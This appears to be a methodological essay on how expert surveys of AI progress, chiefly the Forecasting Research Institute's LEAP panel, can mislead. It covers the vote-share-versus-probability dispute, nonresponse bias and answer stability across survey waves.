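LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The original report by Murphy and colleagues presented the average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and 28% of slow progress. The press repeated this reading. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* treated the figure for rapid progress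 as the experts' odds that the technology leaders' timeline is right.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objects that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, an expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are almost certain of that figure or think it only slightly more likely than not to be right.

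Bouchard also criticized the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. People who expected less progress couldn't choose a scenario that matched their view, and this high starting point may have raised everyone's answers. The report also sometimes left out the phrase "best matching", which made it sound as though experts expected the scenarios to come true as written.

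Connacher Murphy, in a personal capacity, replied that the phrase "best matching" lets the slow scenario cover everything slower, and that the instructions told respondents progress might be uneven. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and other LEAP questions cover more extreme outcomes. Some respondents even thought the slow scenario had already happened. Nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true, but researchers can count a future panel's votes, so they can score the forecasts and reward accuracy.

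Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them can't have considered it a very high bar. Bouchard answered that bias can't be detected from one version of a question, because a defender could explain away any result. Bouchard is right, and only an experiment with a lower starting point would settle the matter. But the claim that the slow scenario is extreme has become less plausible. By May 2026, more than four years before the scenario's deadline, the evaluation group METR had found that an AI model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people about three hours.

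Murphy soon agreed to restore "best matching", and in December 2025, after further argument from titotal, the institute accepted the critics' point about votes and rewrote the result. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This corrected the description, but it couldn't establish how respondents had read the question. At least one panelist, David Mathers, had taken the figure to be the chance that a scenario would win the most votes.

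Confusion like this can make experts who agree look divided. Suppose ten experts all give rapid progress a 30% chance. They also agree that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 10% will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Five of them think the question asks for their own probability and answer 30%. The other five assume the outcome they consider most likely, that progress isn't rapid, and forecast the panel's vote in that case, so they answer 10%.

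The result is exactly the two-camp panel from the start of this report, with the largest possible dip, even though the experts' beliefs are identical. Asking a second, clearer question would reveal the mistake, because the supposed camps would answer it the same way.

There is a third way to answer, which is to average over both outcomes:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

LEAP's scoring penalizes squared errors, so this average earns the best expected score. It happens to be close to the expert's real probability of 30%, which is a partial defense of the original report. But on the same assumptions, an expert who thinks rapid progress is impossible should answer 10%, and one who is certain of it should answer 80%. Beliefs that span 100 percentage points then produce answers that span only 70, which cuts the variance by about half. The question could therefore make experts seem to disagree when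 they have only read it differently, and it could also hide some of the real disagreement among those who read it correctly.

A better survey would ask each expert for their own probability and, separately, for a forecast of the vote. LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is already clearer, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

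### Who answers, and how that changes the shape

Even perfectly worded questions can produce a misleading spread if people with certain opinions are more likely to respond. The table shows how two patterns of response would change the survey results for an imaginary field whose opinions have one peak, at 5%.

| Estimated risk | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 10% | 25% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
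| Response rate if strong opinions attract people | 40% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 40% |
| Respondents in that case | 25% | 19% | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| Response rate if worry attracts people | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Respondents in that case | 7% | 17% | 23% | 27% | 27% |

Overall response rates are 16% in the first case and 15% in the second, about the same as in ESPAI. In the first, the median is still 5%, so a reader who checks only the median would miss the problem. But the mean rises from 11% to 16%, the standard deviation from 15 to 20 points, and the responses have two peaks at opposite ends, where the field has only one. In the second, the median rises to 20% and the standard deviation to 19 points, and the worried experts who form a long tail in the field make up most of the sample.

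If people with moderate views are less likely to respond, a test for two peaks would not reveal it, because the test describes only those who responded. Weighting by career stage or region helps only if career stage or region is related to opinion. ESPAI's comparison of respondents with non-respondents, for example, could reveal a shortage of highly cited researchers, but not a shortage of moderates among them.

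A more direct check is to vary how hard the organizers try to recruit people. If they offer a much larger payment to some experts, chosen at random, and a larger share of that group's answers fall near the middle, the lower-paid group probably exaggerated the extremes.

### The same people nine months later

Repeated surveys can show which individuals have changed their answers. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% at the start of the tournament to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference between the two medians roughly halved, but their ratio fell only from 12 to 8. Karger cautions that news during the tournament, as well as persuasion, may have moved the experts.

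LEAP allows a comparison over a longer period. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents how important AI will be by 2040. They divided 100% probability among the ten levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

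| | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels, several times the average change among experts.

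The overall rise is unlikely to be noise, because random changes of this size would typically move the average of 200 people by only about 0.06 levels. It is much harder to tell why a particular person's answer changed. Someone whose answer fell by more than one level may have been disappointed by AI's progress, or may have interpreted "technology of the century" differently the second time.

By the formula for repeated answers, if errors in the two waves were independent, the error variance of a single answer was at most half the variance of the changes, or about 0.4. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 levels. If the experts' first answers had a standard deviation of 1 level, errors would make up at most about 40% of their variance, and less if some experts really changed their views.

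Reporting only each person's most likely level makes opinion look less stable. The share of experts whose most likely level was "technology of the century" went from 38% to 53%, although their average rose by only a fifth of a level. Someone who gives level 7 a 34% chance and level 8 a 33% chance switches categories by moving just one percentage point from level 7 to level 8.

Attrition also complicates the comparison, which leaves out about a third of the 339 experts and 60 superforecasters in the first three waves. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would be more alike even if nobody had changed their mind.

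A third round would help separate noise from real changes of mind. Errors weaken the correlation between any two rounds, however close together they are, while real changes accumulate over time. If answers are equally reliable in every round and successive changes of mind are independent, the share of variance that reflects beliefs is

r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. Suppose neighboring rounds correlate at 0.7. If the first and third also correlate at 0.7, beliefs have not changed and 30% of the variance is error. If the first and third correlate at only 0.49, the formula gives 1, which means that the answers contain no random error and every change is a change of mind.
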